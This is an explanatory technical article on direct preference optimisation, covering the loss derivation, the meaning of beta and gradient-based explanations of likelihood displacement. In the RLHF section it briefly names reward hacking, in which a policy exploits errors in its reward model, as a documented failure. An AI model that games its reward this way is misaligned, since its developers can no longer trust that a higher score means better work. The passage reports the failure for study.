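# How the gradient of the direct preference optimisation loss changes the likelihood of preferred and dispreferred responses

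## Preference pairs, the KL constraint and the derivation of the loss

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, where a person or another model has judged one response to be better than the other. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) presented it as a simpler way to achieve the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), then the most successful method for fitting language models to human judgements. DPO uses the methods of ordinary supervised training instead of reinforcement learning. It adjusts the model to reduce a single loss, which measures how badly the model accounts for the judges' choices.

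The DPO loss depends on the two responses only through how much more the preferred response has gained in likelihood than the dispreferred one since training began. This difference can grow even when both responses become less likely, as happens in many training runs.

DPO remained a common stage in the training of open models in 2025 and 2026, including those described in *Olmo 3* (2025), *Jais 2* (2026) and *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026). By then, frontier training recipes had moved towards large-scale reinforcement learning and distillation from specialist models, according to *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026).

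### Tokens and the likelihood of a response

A language model writes text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary, which in current models often has more than 100,000 entries. Given the prompt and the tokens so far, the model computes a score, or logit, for every entry in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities for the next token by exponentiating each logit and dividing the result by the sum of all the exponentials.

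The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, write the model as π_θ(y|x), where x is the prompt, y is the response and θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A model seen in this way, as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, goes by the name of a policy. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, which is easier to handle:

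log π_θ(y|x) = Σₜ log π_θ(yₜ | x, earlier tokens of y)

Every term in the sum is negative or zero, so long responses have very low log-probabilities. If a model gives each token in a 100-token response a probability of 0.8, the response's log-probability is about −22 (using natural logarithms, as in all the formulas below), and the chance that the model writes exactly this text is about two in ten billion. The absolute log-probability is therefore a poor measure of quality, so researchers look at how it changes during training. The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt sum to one, so when training makes one response less likely, some other response must become more likely.

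### Supervised fine-tuning and preference pairs

Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which they collect prompts with good example responses and train the model to raise the log-probability of each response. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training with reinforcement learning, describes SFT as giving the model form and preference tuning as giving it taste. SFT cannot use bad responses, because it trains the model to imitate every example. It also needs someone to write or find the good examples, and Rafailov and colleagues note that people often find it easier to compare two answers than to produce an expert one.

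A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a preferred response y_w and a dispreferred response y_l (the letters stand for "winning" and "losing"; many papers say "chosen" and "rejected"). In the procedure that Rafailov and colleagues started from, the model writes both responses after SFT and human labellers pick the better one. Responses from the model being trained are on-policy data, and responses from any other source are off-policy. Much of the data in current use is off-policy. Xu and colleagues, for example, generated responses with 24 models ranging from 0.5 billion to 675 billion parameters. A judge model scored each response for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following, and the researchers paired the highest-scoring response to each prompt with the lowest-scoring one, which gave 245,898 pairs.

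DPO also requires a reference model, π_ref, which is a frozen copy of the model at the start of training. The loss measures change relative to this copy. π_ref is normally the model after SFT. When Rafailov and colleagues had no SFT model that matched the data, they made one by fine-tuning on the preferred responses in the preference data. This choice affects how the likelihood of those responses changes during DPO training.

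### The Bradley-Terry model

Learning from comparisons requires some assumption about how judges make them. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, published in 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden score, its reward r(x,y), and that a judge prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability

p(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = exp(r(x,y₁)) / [exp(r(x,y₁)) + exp(r(x,y₂))]

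Dividing the top and the bottom of the fraction by exp(r(x,y₁)) gives a shorter form:

p(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two responses have equal rewards, the judge picks each with probability 0.5. If one response's reward is higher by one unit, the judge picks it with probability 0.73, and if it is higher by three units, with probability 0.95.

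The formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding 10 to the reward of every response to a given prompt does not change the model's predictions. Comparisons between responses to one prompt therefore give no information about the absolute level of reward, however many a developer collects. The derivation of DPO relies on this property, which also causes most of DPO's problems.

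### The two-stage method that DPO replaced

RLHF uses the Bradley-Terry model to train a separate network, the reward model r_φ. Developers typically take the SFT model, add a layer that outputs a single number, and minimise the average over the data of

−log σ(r_φ(x,y_w) − r_φ(x,y_l))

The loss is small when the reward model scores the preferred response well above the dispreferred one. In the next stage, the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), shifts the policy towards responses with higher scores.

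Left alone, this second stage tends to go wrong. The reward model is accurate only for text of the sort on which it was trained, and a policy under pressure to score well will find text of some other sort that scores highly and reads badly. The objective for the second stage therefore contains a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

maximise over π: E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

E[…] is an average over prompts from the dataset and responses that the policy π writes. The second term contains the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

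KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)], with y again written by π

The quantity inside the brackets is the log-ratio of a response, which is its log-probability under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference model. The divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probability to every response and positive otherwise. The coefficient β sets how much the reward must increase to offset a given amount of divergence.

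Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the KL penalty. It keeps the policy near the text on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety, since without it the best policy would put all its probability on the highest-scoring response. The penalty is larger for raising a rare response's probability than for the reverse change. Suppose the reference model gives a response a probability of 0.0001 and the policy raises this to 0.1, taking the probability proportionally from all other responses. The divergence is about 0.60. If the policy instead cuts a response from 0.1 to 0.0001 and redistributes the probability proportionally, the divergence is only about 0.10. The KL term mostly penalises writing what the reference model would rarely write, and is not designed to keep any particular response likely.

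In practice, developers often subtract the penalty from the reward, so that the algorithm maximises r_φ(x,y) minus β times the log-ratio (*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, 2025). The procedure needs several large networks and fresh samples from the policy throughout training. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) calls it "fiddly" and lists reward hacking, in which the policy exploits errors in the reward model, among its documented failures.

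### From the objective to the loss

Rafailov and colleagues started from a result already known in reinforcement learning, that the KL-penalised objective has a closed-form solution. Their contribution was to rearrange that solution to express the reward in terms of the optimal policy. The derivation takes four steps, and Lambert goes through the algebra line by line in *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF.

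**Solve the objective.** Fix a prompt x. Both terms of the objective are averages over responses that π writes, so they combine into one:

E[r(x,y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))]

Maximising this is the same as minimising it after division by −β. Since r/β equals log exp(r/β), the reward can then move inside the logarithm:

minimise E[log( π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β)) )]

This looks like a KL divergence between π and the expression in the denominator. It falls short of being one because the denominator, summed over all responses, does not come to one and so is not a probability distribution. Dividing by the sum repairs that. The sum is the partition function,

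Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β)

and the repaired distribution is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

The quantity to minimise is then KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). Z(x) depends only on the reference model, the rewards and β, so changing the policy does not affect it. By Gibbs' inequality, a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best policy is π*.

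The solution π* multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's reward, then divides by Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to one. This formula cannot be used directly because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, the size of the text vocabulary in the Apertus models, there are more than 10⁵¹¹ sequences of exactly 100 tokens. That is too many terms to add up, so developers turned to reinforcement learning to approximate π*.

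**Write the reward in terms of the policy.** Take logarithms of the formula for π* and solve for r:

r(x,y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Each reward function thus has an optimal policy, which determines the reward up to a term that depends only on the prompt. The remaining term, β times the log-ratio, is the implicit reward. The original paper's subtitle, *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*, refers to this identity.

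**Subtract.** The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, and β log Z(x) appears in both:

r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l) = β [log(π*(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π*(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x))]

The loss no longer contains the uncomputable term. The expression in brackets is the margin, which is the log-ratio of the preferred response minus that of the dispreferred one. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) rearranges the same equation to show that, at the optimum, the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities under the policy equals the gap under the reference model plus the difference in reward divided by β.

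**Fit the policy to the data.** The true rewards and π* are unknown. So replace π* with the trainable policy π_θ, and look for the parameters that make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry model. Maximising a probability is the same as minimising its negative logarithm, which gives the DPO loss:

L_DPO = −E[log σ( β log(π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)) )]

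The loss is the average of −log σ(β × margin) over the pairs in the dataset. When training begins, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every margin is zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. The loss for each pair falls as its margin grows. Computing it requires four log-probabilities, one for each response under each model, and the two from the reference model can be computed in advance. Training involves no sampling and no separate reward model. In *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, Lambert regards the lower barrier to experimenting as the most important effect of DPO, which seems right given how quickly developers of open models adopted DPO.

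The derivation is sound, but people sometimes read too much into it. It assumes that π can be any probability distribution over responses. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) states the exact correspondence between rewards and policies for this unrestricted case, which it calls tabular. A neural network is more restricted because it computes all its probabilities from shared parameters, so changing the probability of one response changes others. The derivation also describes only the policy that training would reach with ideal data, not how probabilities change during training. Finally, the term that cancelled was the one that fixed the level of the two log-ratios.

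### What β means at each step

The parameter β plays a somewhat different role at each step of the derivation. In the objective, it sets how much reward is subtracted for each unit of divergence from the reference model. In the formula for π*, it acts as a temperature. A small β makes exp(r/β) rise steeply with r, so the highest-reward responses take nearly all the probability, while a large β leaves the reference model almost unchanged. In the implicit reward, β converts changes in log-probability into units of reward.

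In the loss, β multiplies the margin, and so determines how large the margin must be for the implicit reward to predict a preference with a given probability. For a probability of 0.95, β times the margin has to reach about 2.9. The margin must therefore be about 2.9 with β = 1, and about 29 with β = 0.1, the default in the original experiments. The larger margin requires the preferred response to become some six trillion times more likely relative to the dispreferred one. This is less extreme than it sounds when spread over a few hundred tokens, but a loss with β = 0.1 still keeps rewarding very large changes in relative likelihood.

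Values of β from different papers are not always comparable. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.5 for their summarisation task and 0.1 elsewhere. Xu and colleagues used 0.1 when they trained on fresh samples from the policy, and 25 when they trained their larger model on a fixed dataset. They used the value of 25 in a variant of the loss that divides each log-probability by the length of the response. If both responses are 250 tokens long, a β of 25 in that variant is equivalent to 0.1 in the standard loss.

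Lambert repeats the usual advice that a large β keeps the policy close to the reference model and a small β lets it move further away. The formula for π* supports this, but training results support it only in part. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, shows that the β in the loss is the KL coefficient divided by the amount of noise in the judges' choices, and that it also scales the size of every training step. He trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters at several values of β, using plain gradient descent and one fixed learning rate. The final divergence from the reference model was 0.83 per token at β = 0.002 and 0.54 at β = 0.01, as the usual advice predicts. At the smallest values, however, the policy barely moved because the training steps were too small. Adaptive optimisers such as AdamW, which most developers use, hide much of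 this effect until β is very small. For ordinary settings, the usual advice is probably a fair guide to whether a change in β will raise or lower the divergence, but not to the size of the change.

### When the preferred response should lose probability

It is tempting to assume that a response which wins its comparison ought to become more likely. The formula for π* does not bear this out. Rearranged, it gives the log-ratio of any response at the optimum:

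log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) = [r(x,y) − β log Z(x)] / β

The left side is positive, meaning the response has gained probability, only if r(x,y) exceeds β log Z(x). This threshold is the same for every response to the prompt, and the rival response's reward enters it in the same way as any other response's reward.

*Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) interprets β log Z(x) as a "soft" value of the reference model. When β is very large, this value approaches the average reward of the reference model's responses, and as β shrinks towards zero, it rises towards the highest reward any response can get. A response's reward must therefore exceed a kind of average over the reference model's possible responses, with extra weight on those with higher rewards.

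Suppose that β = 1 and that a prompt has only three possible responses: the preferred response y_w, the dispreferred response y_l, and a third response C that no judge saw.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Reference probability × exp(reward) | Probability at the optimum | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C (unseen) | 0.50 | 2 | 3.69 | 0.78 | +0.45 |
| y_w (preferred) | 0.30 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.17 | −0.55 |
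| y_l (dispreferred) | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.04 | −1.55 |

The fourth column sums to Z = 4.71, so the threshold log Z is 1.55, and only C has a reward above it. Judges would choose the preferred response over the dispreferred one 73% of the time, yet its probability at the optimum drops from 0.30 to 0.17. The dispreferred response drops further, from 0.20 to 0.04. Training has still succeeded by every measure that DPO uses, because the margin is exactly 1, the difference between the two rewards, and the loss on a pair in which y_w won has fallen from 0.69 to 0.31.

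Changing β would not prevent y_w from losing probability. The threshold is 1.33 at β = 10 and 1.93 at β = 0.1, and it never falls below the average reward under the reference model, which is 1.3. Any response whose reward is below that average therefore loses probability at the optimum for every value of β, no matter how many comparisons it wins against worse responses.

The example specifies the reward of C, but DPO has no access to that reward. Its data consist of comparisons between y_w and y_l, which determine only the margin between those two. If C were a terrible response, the data and the loss would be the same. The example therefore shows that the likelihood of the preferred response can fall under perfect optimisation, but it leaves open whether the falls in real training are harmless in the same way.

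### Likelihood displacement

Razin and colleagues coined the term likelihood displacement for cases where training with a preference loss reduces the loss but also lowers the average log-probability of the preferred responses in the dataset. Displacement occurs for a single pair if the log-probability of its preferred response falls. If the pair's margin has also grown, the log-probability of its dispreferred response must have fallen by more. The definition covers DPO and other losses that depend on the gap between the two log-probabilities. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) uses the term "likelihood collapse" for the case in which both responses become less likely.

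The definition applies whether or not the outcome is bad. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, for instance because they mean the same thing, and catastrophic when they are substantially worse. There is also some reason to think that a fall in the preferred response's likelihood is not always harmful, because the preferred responses in a dataset are better than their partners but need not be better than what the model already writes. In *Olmo 3*, for example, SFT on preferred responses from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model made the Olmo model worse, whereas DPO on the same responses, paired with worse ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, produced strong gains in mathematics and coding.

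Displacement still came as a surprise because it contradicts the standard account of DPO. Rafailov and colleagues wrote in the original paper that the gradient of the loss, which the optimiser uses to update the parameters, "increases the likelihood of the preferred completions" and decreases that of the dispreferred ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, still presents this as a direct consequence of the loss. Lambert gives the same reading of the gradient formula in his lecture, but warns a little later that the preferred response can become less likely. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026), which concerns DPO for speech synthesis, states more carefully that the margin can grow because the preferred response becomes more likely, because the dispreferred response becomes less likely, or because both become less likely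 and the dispreferred one falls faster. For a given margin, the loss is the same in all three cases.

By 2024 the last of these cases had turned out to be common. Razin and colleagues cite six earlier papers in which both probabilities tended to decrease during training. One of them, *From r to Q* (2024), shares authors with the original DPO paper. Under the heading "Likelihoods should decrease when using DPO", it dismisses the original reading as surface-level. In its experiments, Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, was trained to summarise Reddit posts. When SFT preceded DPO, the implicit rewards of both responses declined while the margin between them grew. Without SFT, the implicit reward of the preferred responses stayed above zero.

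Their explanation follows from the definition of KL divergence. The average log-ratio over responses sampled from the reference model is −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is negative whenever the policy differs from the reference model. (In the example with three responses, this average is −0.25.) Typical samples from the reference model must therefore lose likelihood. If developers fine-tuned the reference model on the preferred responses, those responses are roughly its typical samples, so we should expect their likelihood to fall.

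The identity is true, and it probably explains part of what people see in practice, because SFT on preferred responses is common. But it only describes an average, so it does not determine which responses become less likely, by how much, or where their probability goes. It also assumes that the reference model closely matches the distribution of preferred responses, which a short round of SFT may not achieve. The strongest evidence against it as a full explanation is that Razin and colleagues observed displacement in base models that had not gone through SFT, trained on a single prompt with single-token responses. At least part of the cause must therefore lie in the individual updates that DPO makes.

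## The gradient of the loss, term by term

At each training step, the optimiser computes the gradient of the loss, which is a list with one number per parameter showing how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased. It then moves all the parameters a short way in the opposite direction. The gradient therefore determines how the likelihoods of the preferred and dispreferred responses change during training, whatever policy DPO would reach in the end.

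### Differentiating the loss

Write m for the margin of a single pair, so that the loss on the pair is −log σ(βm). The derivative of −log σ(u) with respect to u is −σ(−u). The gradient of the margin is

∇m = ∇ log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_l|x)

where ∇ means the gradient with respect to the parameters θ. The two reference log-probabilities in the margin do not depend on θ, so they drop out. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss is

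∇L = −β × σ(−βm) × [∇ log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_l|x)]

Rafailov and colleagues give this formula in the main text of the original paper. The derivation in their appendix reverses the sign inside σ, which would put the most weight on pairs the model already orders correctly, so readers should follow the main text.

The bracket sets the direction of the update. Its first term is the gradient that SFT would use to make the preferred response more likely, and its second term is the corresponding gradient for the dispreferred response, with the sign reversed. The two terms have the same coefficient and change the same parameters, so the second can also change the likelihood of y_w. The size of this effect depends on the overlap between the two gradients. The formula guarantees only that a small enough step of plain gradient descent will not reduce the pair's own margin.

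The factor σ(−βm) is the weight of the pair. It equals 1 − σ(βm), the probability under the implicit reward that the judge would have made the opposite choice. The weight is 0.5 when the margin is zero, approaches 0 as the margin grows, and approaches 1 when the model strongly favours the dispreferred response. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) derives the weight's derivative with respect to βm as −σ(βm)σ(−βm), so the weight falls fastest around a margin of zero, where training starts.

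This weighting concentrates training on the pairs that the model gets wrong, which is sensible if the labels are right. Houliston, Pace and colleagues (2024) point out in *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* that the weighting also favours mislabelled pairs. A model that has learnt from correctly labelled pairs tends to have a negative margin on a mislabelled one. With β = 0.1 and a margin of −20, for example, the weight is 0.88, so the bad label has more influence than at the start of training.

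### The reference model affects only the weight

The reference model does not appear in the bracket, so for a given policy it can change only the weight of each pair, through the margin inside σ. Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025) therefore describe it in *Pre-DPO* as a "data weight adjuster". With the usual reference model, every pair starts with the same weight, however easy or hard it is. Pan and colleagues considered this wasteful, so they trained a model once, then restarted from the original model with the trained one as the reference. Scores rose by an average of 2.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 2.6 points on Arena-Hard, two benchmarks of instruction following.

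The formula also shows that DPO ties the policy only weakly to the reference model. In the RLHF objective, the KL penalty can push the policy back when it has drifted too far. The DPO weight can become very small but never negative, so a pair's gradient may almost stop raising its margin but never lowers it. If both log-ratios fall by the same amount, the weight does not change.

### What happens without the weight

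Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with a baseline called unlikelihood, which maximises log π_θ(y_w|x) and minimises log π_θ(y_l|x), with an optional coefficient between 0 and 1 on the second term. When this coefficient is 1, the update for a pair has the same direction as in DPO, but its weight is constant and so does not depend on the reference model.

The baseline was usable in the simplest task, continuing film reviews with positive sentiment. The paper leaves it out of the summarisation and dialogue experiments because its responses were mostly meaningless. The appendix shows two of its attempts to summarise Reddit posts. Each contains a few words connected with the post, then the word "when" repeated many times.

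"Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model" attributes the unweighted loss's failure to unconstrained minimisation of likelihood. A log-probability has no lower limit, so the unweighted loss can keep falling as the dispreferred response becomes less likely. In DPO, the gradient shrinks as the margin between the two responses grows. The evidence is only two samples, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of the weight from that of the reference model. Still, it suggests that updating in the DPO direction is safe only if something eventually stops the update.

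### A worked example

The following invented figures show how the weight and the loss respond to changes in the two log-ratios when β = 0.1.

| State of the pair | Log-ratio of y_w | Log-ratio of y_l | Margin | Weight | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| Both have fallen | −2 | −12 | 10 | 0.269 | 0.313 |
| They have moved apart | +5 | −5 | 10 | 0.269 | 0.313 |

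When both likelihoods have fallen, the preferred response is about 7.4 times less likely than at the start, and the dispreferred response about 163,000 times less likely. When the likelihoods have moved apart, the preferred response is about 148 times more likely than at the start. The loss and the weight are the same in both cases, so DPO cannot respond to the fall in the likelihood of y_w, and a developer who watches only the loss cannot see it. The code that Rafailov and colleagues published returns each response's implicit reward alongside the loss, and plotting the two rewards separately would show the difference.

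### How β determines when a pair stops contributing

The weight depends on β times the margin, so a larger β makes it fade sooner.

| Margin | Weight at β = 0.1 | Weight at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.378 | 0.076 |
| 10 | 0.269 | 0.0067 |
| 30 | 0.047 | 0.0000003 |

When β = 0.5, a pair with a margin of 30 has a weight of about 3 in 10 million, so it has practically stopped contributing to the gradient. When β = 0.1, a pair with the same margin still has almost a tenth of its initial weight.

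The β at the front of the formula scales every step and has the opposite effect. Its product with the weight starts at 0.25 for β = 0.5 and at 0.05 for β = 0.1. The products are equal at a margin of about 5, and above that the smaller β gives the larger product. AdamW mostly cancels the β at the front because it divides each step by a running measure of recent gradient sizes, but it does not cancel the differences in weight between pairs in a batch.

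If each step also lowers the preferred response a little, a small β gives those losses more time to accumulate.

### The asymmetry between the two probabilities

Many explanations of likelihood displacement start from a different derivative, taken with respect to the probabilities instead of the parameters. Let X_w = π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) and X_l = π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x). These are the exponentials of the two log-ratios, and both equal 1 at the start. In these terms the loss on a pair is

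L = −log [X_w^β / (X_w^β + X_l^β)]

and its derivatives are

∂L/∂X_w = −β σ(−βm) / X_w and ∂L/∂X_l = +β σ(−βm) / X_l

The size of the loss's derivative with respect to X_w, divided by the size of its derivative with respect to X_l, is X_l / X_w, which equals exp(−m). At a margin of 10, the loss is about 22,000 times more sensitive to a change in X_l than to an equal change in X_w.

Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO*, derived this ratio and concluded that DPO lowers the probability of dispreferred responses faster than it raises that of preferred ones, so models would learn to avoid dispreferred responses more readily than to produce preferred ones. They argue that the ratio is always below 1 during training because X_w rises above 1 and X_l falls below it. That premise fails whenever the preferred response loses probability, but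 their conclusion about the ratio still holds because the ratio is below 1 whenever the margin is positive. They ran no experiments. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SGDPO*, later plotted the same derivatives for β = 0.1. Where X_l is small, the arrows in their plot point almost entirely towards lower X_l.

*Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the same feature by mapping the loss for a pair whose reference probabilities are 0.4 and 0.1. The loss is lowest when the dispreferred probability is close to zero, almost regardless of the preferred probability.

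The algebra is correct, but it describes an optimiser that could adjust the two probabilities directly, whereas a real optimiser adjusts parameters. The derivatives of the loss with respect to the two log-probabilities are equal and opposite at every margin, −βσ(−βm) for the preferred response and +βσ(−βm) for the dispreferred one. The imbalance appears only in derivatives with respect to the probabilities themselves. Suppose the dispreferred response has 100 extra tokens, each with a probability of 0.8, and the two responses are otherwise equally likely. The dispreferred response is then about five billion times less probable before training begins. Derivatives with respect to the raw probabilities would differ by the same factor at the first step, although nothing has gone wrong.

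### The "3D-properties"

*3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2024) traces three of DPO's problems to this asymmetry. The three Ds are a drastic drop in the likelihood of dispreferred responses, a degradation of training into merely suppressing those responses, and a dispersion of probability to responses outside the dataset.

Yan and colleagues consider the case where β is below 1 and the dispreferred response's probability, π_θ(y_l|x), approaches zero. The derivative of the loss with respect to π_θ(y_l|x) then grows in proportion to π_θ(y_l|x)^(β − 1), while the derivative with respect to the preferred response's probability shrinks in proportion to π_θ(y_l|x)^β. For β = 0.1, a further millionfold fall in π_θ(y_l|x) makes the first derivative about 250,000 times larger and the second about four times smaller. They infer that DPO loses its ability to control the preferred response's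 probability. That probability then tends to fall along with the dispreferred one, because the two responses often share tokens and patterns, and other responses gain the lost probability.

They demonstrated this with a toy model, a three-layer network that takes one of four prompts and assigns probabilities to ten responses. Four of the responses were preferred, four were dispreferred, and two never appeared in the training pairs. The preferred and dispreferred responses each started with a probability of 0.12. At first the preferred responses became more likely and the dispreferred ones less likely. Later the preferred responses also became less likely, and the unseen ones became more likely. The plots in the 2025 conference version cover 2,000 passes through the data, and their axes extend up to 10³⁸ for the derivatives and down to 10⁻³⁸ for the likelihoods.

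The experiment shows that displacement can occur in a very small network, but not that the asymmetry causes it. Each toy response is a single output, so there are no shared tokens that could lower the preferred response's likelihood. If every prompt had its own independent logits, DPO would raise that likelihood at each step, however unequal the derivatives became. The decline presumably comes from the network layers that all the prompts share. Training also probably could not have continued if the gradient with respect to the parameters had grown to anything like 10³⁸.

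Yan and colleagues also trained two Baichuan2 models on mathematics problems, using four combinations of on-policy and off-policy responses. The table shows how much DPO changed the average log-probability per token.

| Preferred / dispreferred responses | 13B: preferred | 13B: dispreferred | 33B: preferred | 33B: dispreferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy / on-policy | −0.050 | −0.059 | −0.003 | −0.004 |
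| Off-policy / on-policy | +0.051 | −0.306 | +0.158 | −0.073 |
| On-policy / off-policy | +0.068 | −0.174 | +0.002 | −0.313 |
| Off-policy / off-policy | +0.085 | −0.116 | +0.057 | −0.078 |

(The 33-billion-parameter model wrote the on-policy responses for both models, on the assumption that their outputs are similar.)

These results fit the theory poorly. The preferred responses lost likelihood only when both responses were on-policy, which is also when the dispreferred responses lost the least. That combination also produced the best answers in the paper's tests. In the larger model, when the preferred responses were off-policy and the dispreferred ones on-policy, the likelihood of the preferred responses moved about twice as far. The data support the weaker claim that the sources of the two responses strongly affect how far the likelihood of each one moves.

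Yan and colleagues also compare DPO with training a separate reward model. They show that the reward-model loss has equal and opposite derivatives with respect to the two rewards, and conclude that reward models do not have the 3D-properties. But the DPO loss also has equal and opposite derivatives with respect to its two implicit rewards. The paper compares derivatives with respect to rewards for the reward model with derivatives with respect to probabilities for DPO. Reward models may well be more stable to train, as the paper's experiments suggest, but this algebra does not explain why.

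### Does the gradient explode?

Several papers claim that the gradient becomes enormous as the probability of the dispreferred response approaches zero. In *InfoPO*, Xiao, Ge and colleagues (2025) write ∇ log π as ∇π / π and argue that a tiny denominator produces a huge parameter update, which also lowers the probability of the preferred response. Cho and colleagues attribute "unbounded updates and numerical issues" to the factor 1/π_θ(y_l|x). Houliston and colleagues make the milder claim that low-probability responses receive stronger updates.

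A small denominator makes a fraction large only if the numerator does not shrink with it, and here it does. Consider a single token k to which the softmax function gives the probability p_k. The gradient of p_k with respect to the logits is p_k × (e_k − p), where p is the list of all the token probabilities and e_k is a list with 1 in position k and 0 everywhere else. Dividing by p_k gives

∂ log p_k / ∂(logits) = e_k − p

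The small factor has cancelled. *ProFit* (2026) gives the norm, or length, of this gradient as the square root of (1 − p_k)² plus the sum of the squares of the other probabilities. These probabilities add up to 1 − p_k, so the sum of their squares is at most (1 − p_k)². The norm is therefore at most √2 × (1 − p_k), which never exceeds √2, about 1.41.

Suppose training lowers a token's probability from 0.1 to one in ten billion. The derivative of its log-probability with respect to its probability rises from 10 to ten billion, but the norm of the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the logits is between 0.9 and 1.27 before the change and between 1 and 1.41 after it.

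Where the two responses have the same preceding text but different next tokens, the two copies of p cancel and the bracket in the DPO formula becomes e_w − e_l, where w and l now denote the two tokens. This vector has norm √2 whatever the tokens' probabilities.

The chain rule gives the parameter gradient by multiplying the logit gradient by the matrix of derivatives of each logit with respect to each parameter. This matrix contains no factor of 1/p_k. The log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so its gradient is a sum of these products, one per token. The gradient can be large because the response is long or because the network is sensitive to small changes in its parameters, but a low probability alone cannot make it grow without limit.

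DPO then multiplies this gradient by β and the weight. If the probability of the dispreferred response approaches zero while that of the preferred response holds steady, the weight also approaches zero, so the full update should normally shrink. The published code works with log-probabilities throughout and never divides by a probability, so numerical problems are not inevitable.

Yan and colleagues partly concede this in their appendix, where they find that the token-level gradients of the two responses are on the same scale and that DPO may therefore be numerically stable for a single token. They maintain that the 3D-properties still matter over a whole sequence. But the gradient for a sequence is the sum of its token-level gradients, so the factor of 1/π does not reappear in a long response.

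When Xiao and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, the likelihood of preferred responses fell less with their own loss than with DPO. Their loss keeps the preferred term at full strength and multiplies the dispreferred term by X_l, which shrinks as the dispreferred response becomes less likely. This could limit the fall in the preferred response's likelihood whether or not the DPO gradient explodes.

### Unlikely tokens still count for more

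Houliston and colleagues' milder claim is partly right, because the logit gradient does depend on 1 − p_k. *GAW-PO* (2026) measures the gradient by the sum of its entries' absolute values, which is exactly 2(1 − p_k). By both this measure and the Euclidean norm, the gradient is almost zero for a token with a probability close to 1. The Euclidean norm is at most 0.014 for a token with a probability of 0.99 and at least 0.99 for one with a probability of 0.01, so the second is at least 70 times larger. *GAW-PO* notes that a few low-probability tokens can therefore dominate the gradient of an entire preferred response.

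The best measurements of this effect come from reinforcement learning. In *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on logic puzzles using GRPO, a method that scores several sampled responses to each prompt relative to one another. A token's gradient norm over all the model's parameters was roughly proportional to 1 − p. Updating only the tokens with probabilities below 0.25 changed the probabilities of tokens above 0.75 more than updating only those likely tokens did. Slightly fewer than half of the likely tokens that training was supposed to reinforce became more likely.

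GRPO weights tokens differently from DPO, so these figures may not apply to DPO, but the softmax algebra is the same. Off-policy preference data probably contain more unlikely tokens than a model's own samples, so the effect could be stronger in DPO.

The dependence on 1 − p_k also creates an asymmetry between the two responses. As a token's probability rises towards 1, its logit gradient shrinks towards zero, which limits further increases. When a token's probability is being lowered, its logit gradient grows slightly and then stays near its maximum, so only the DPO weight can stop the decrease. The gradient's norm is closest to √2 when a single other token holds nearly all the remaining probability. That token then receives most of the upward push on the logits, which is the start of the squeezing effect.

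## What the KL constraint leaves undetermined

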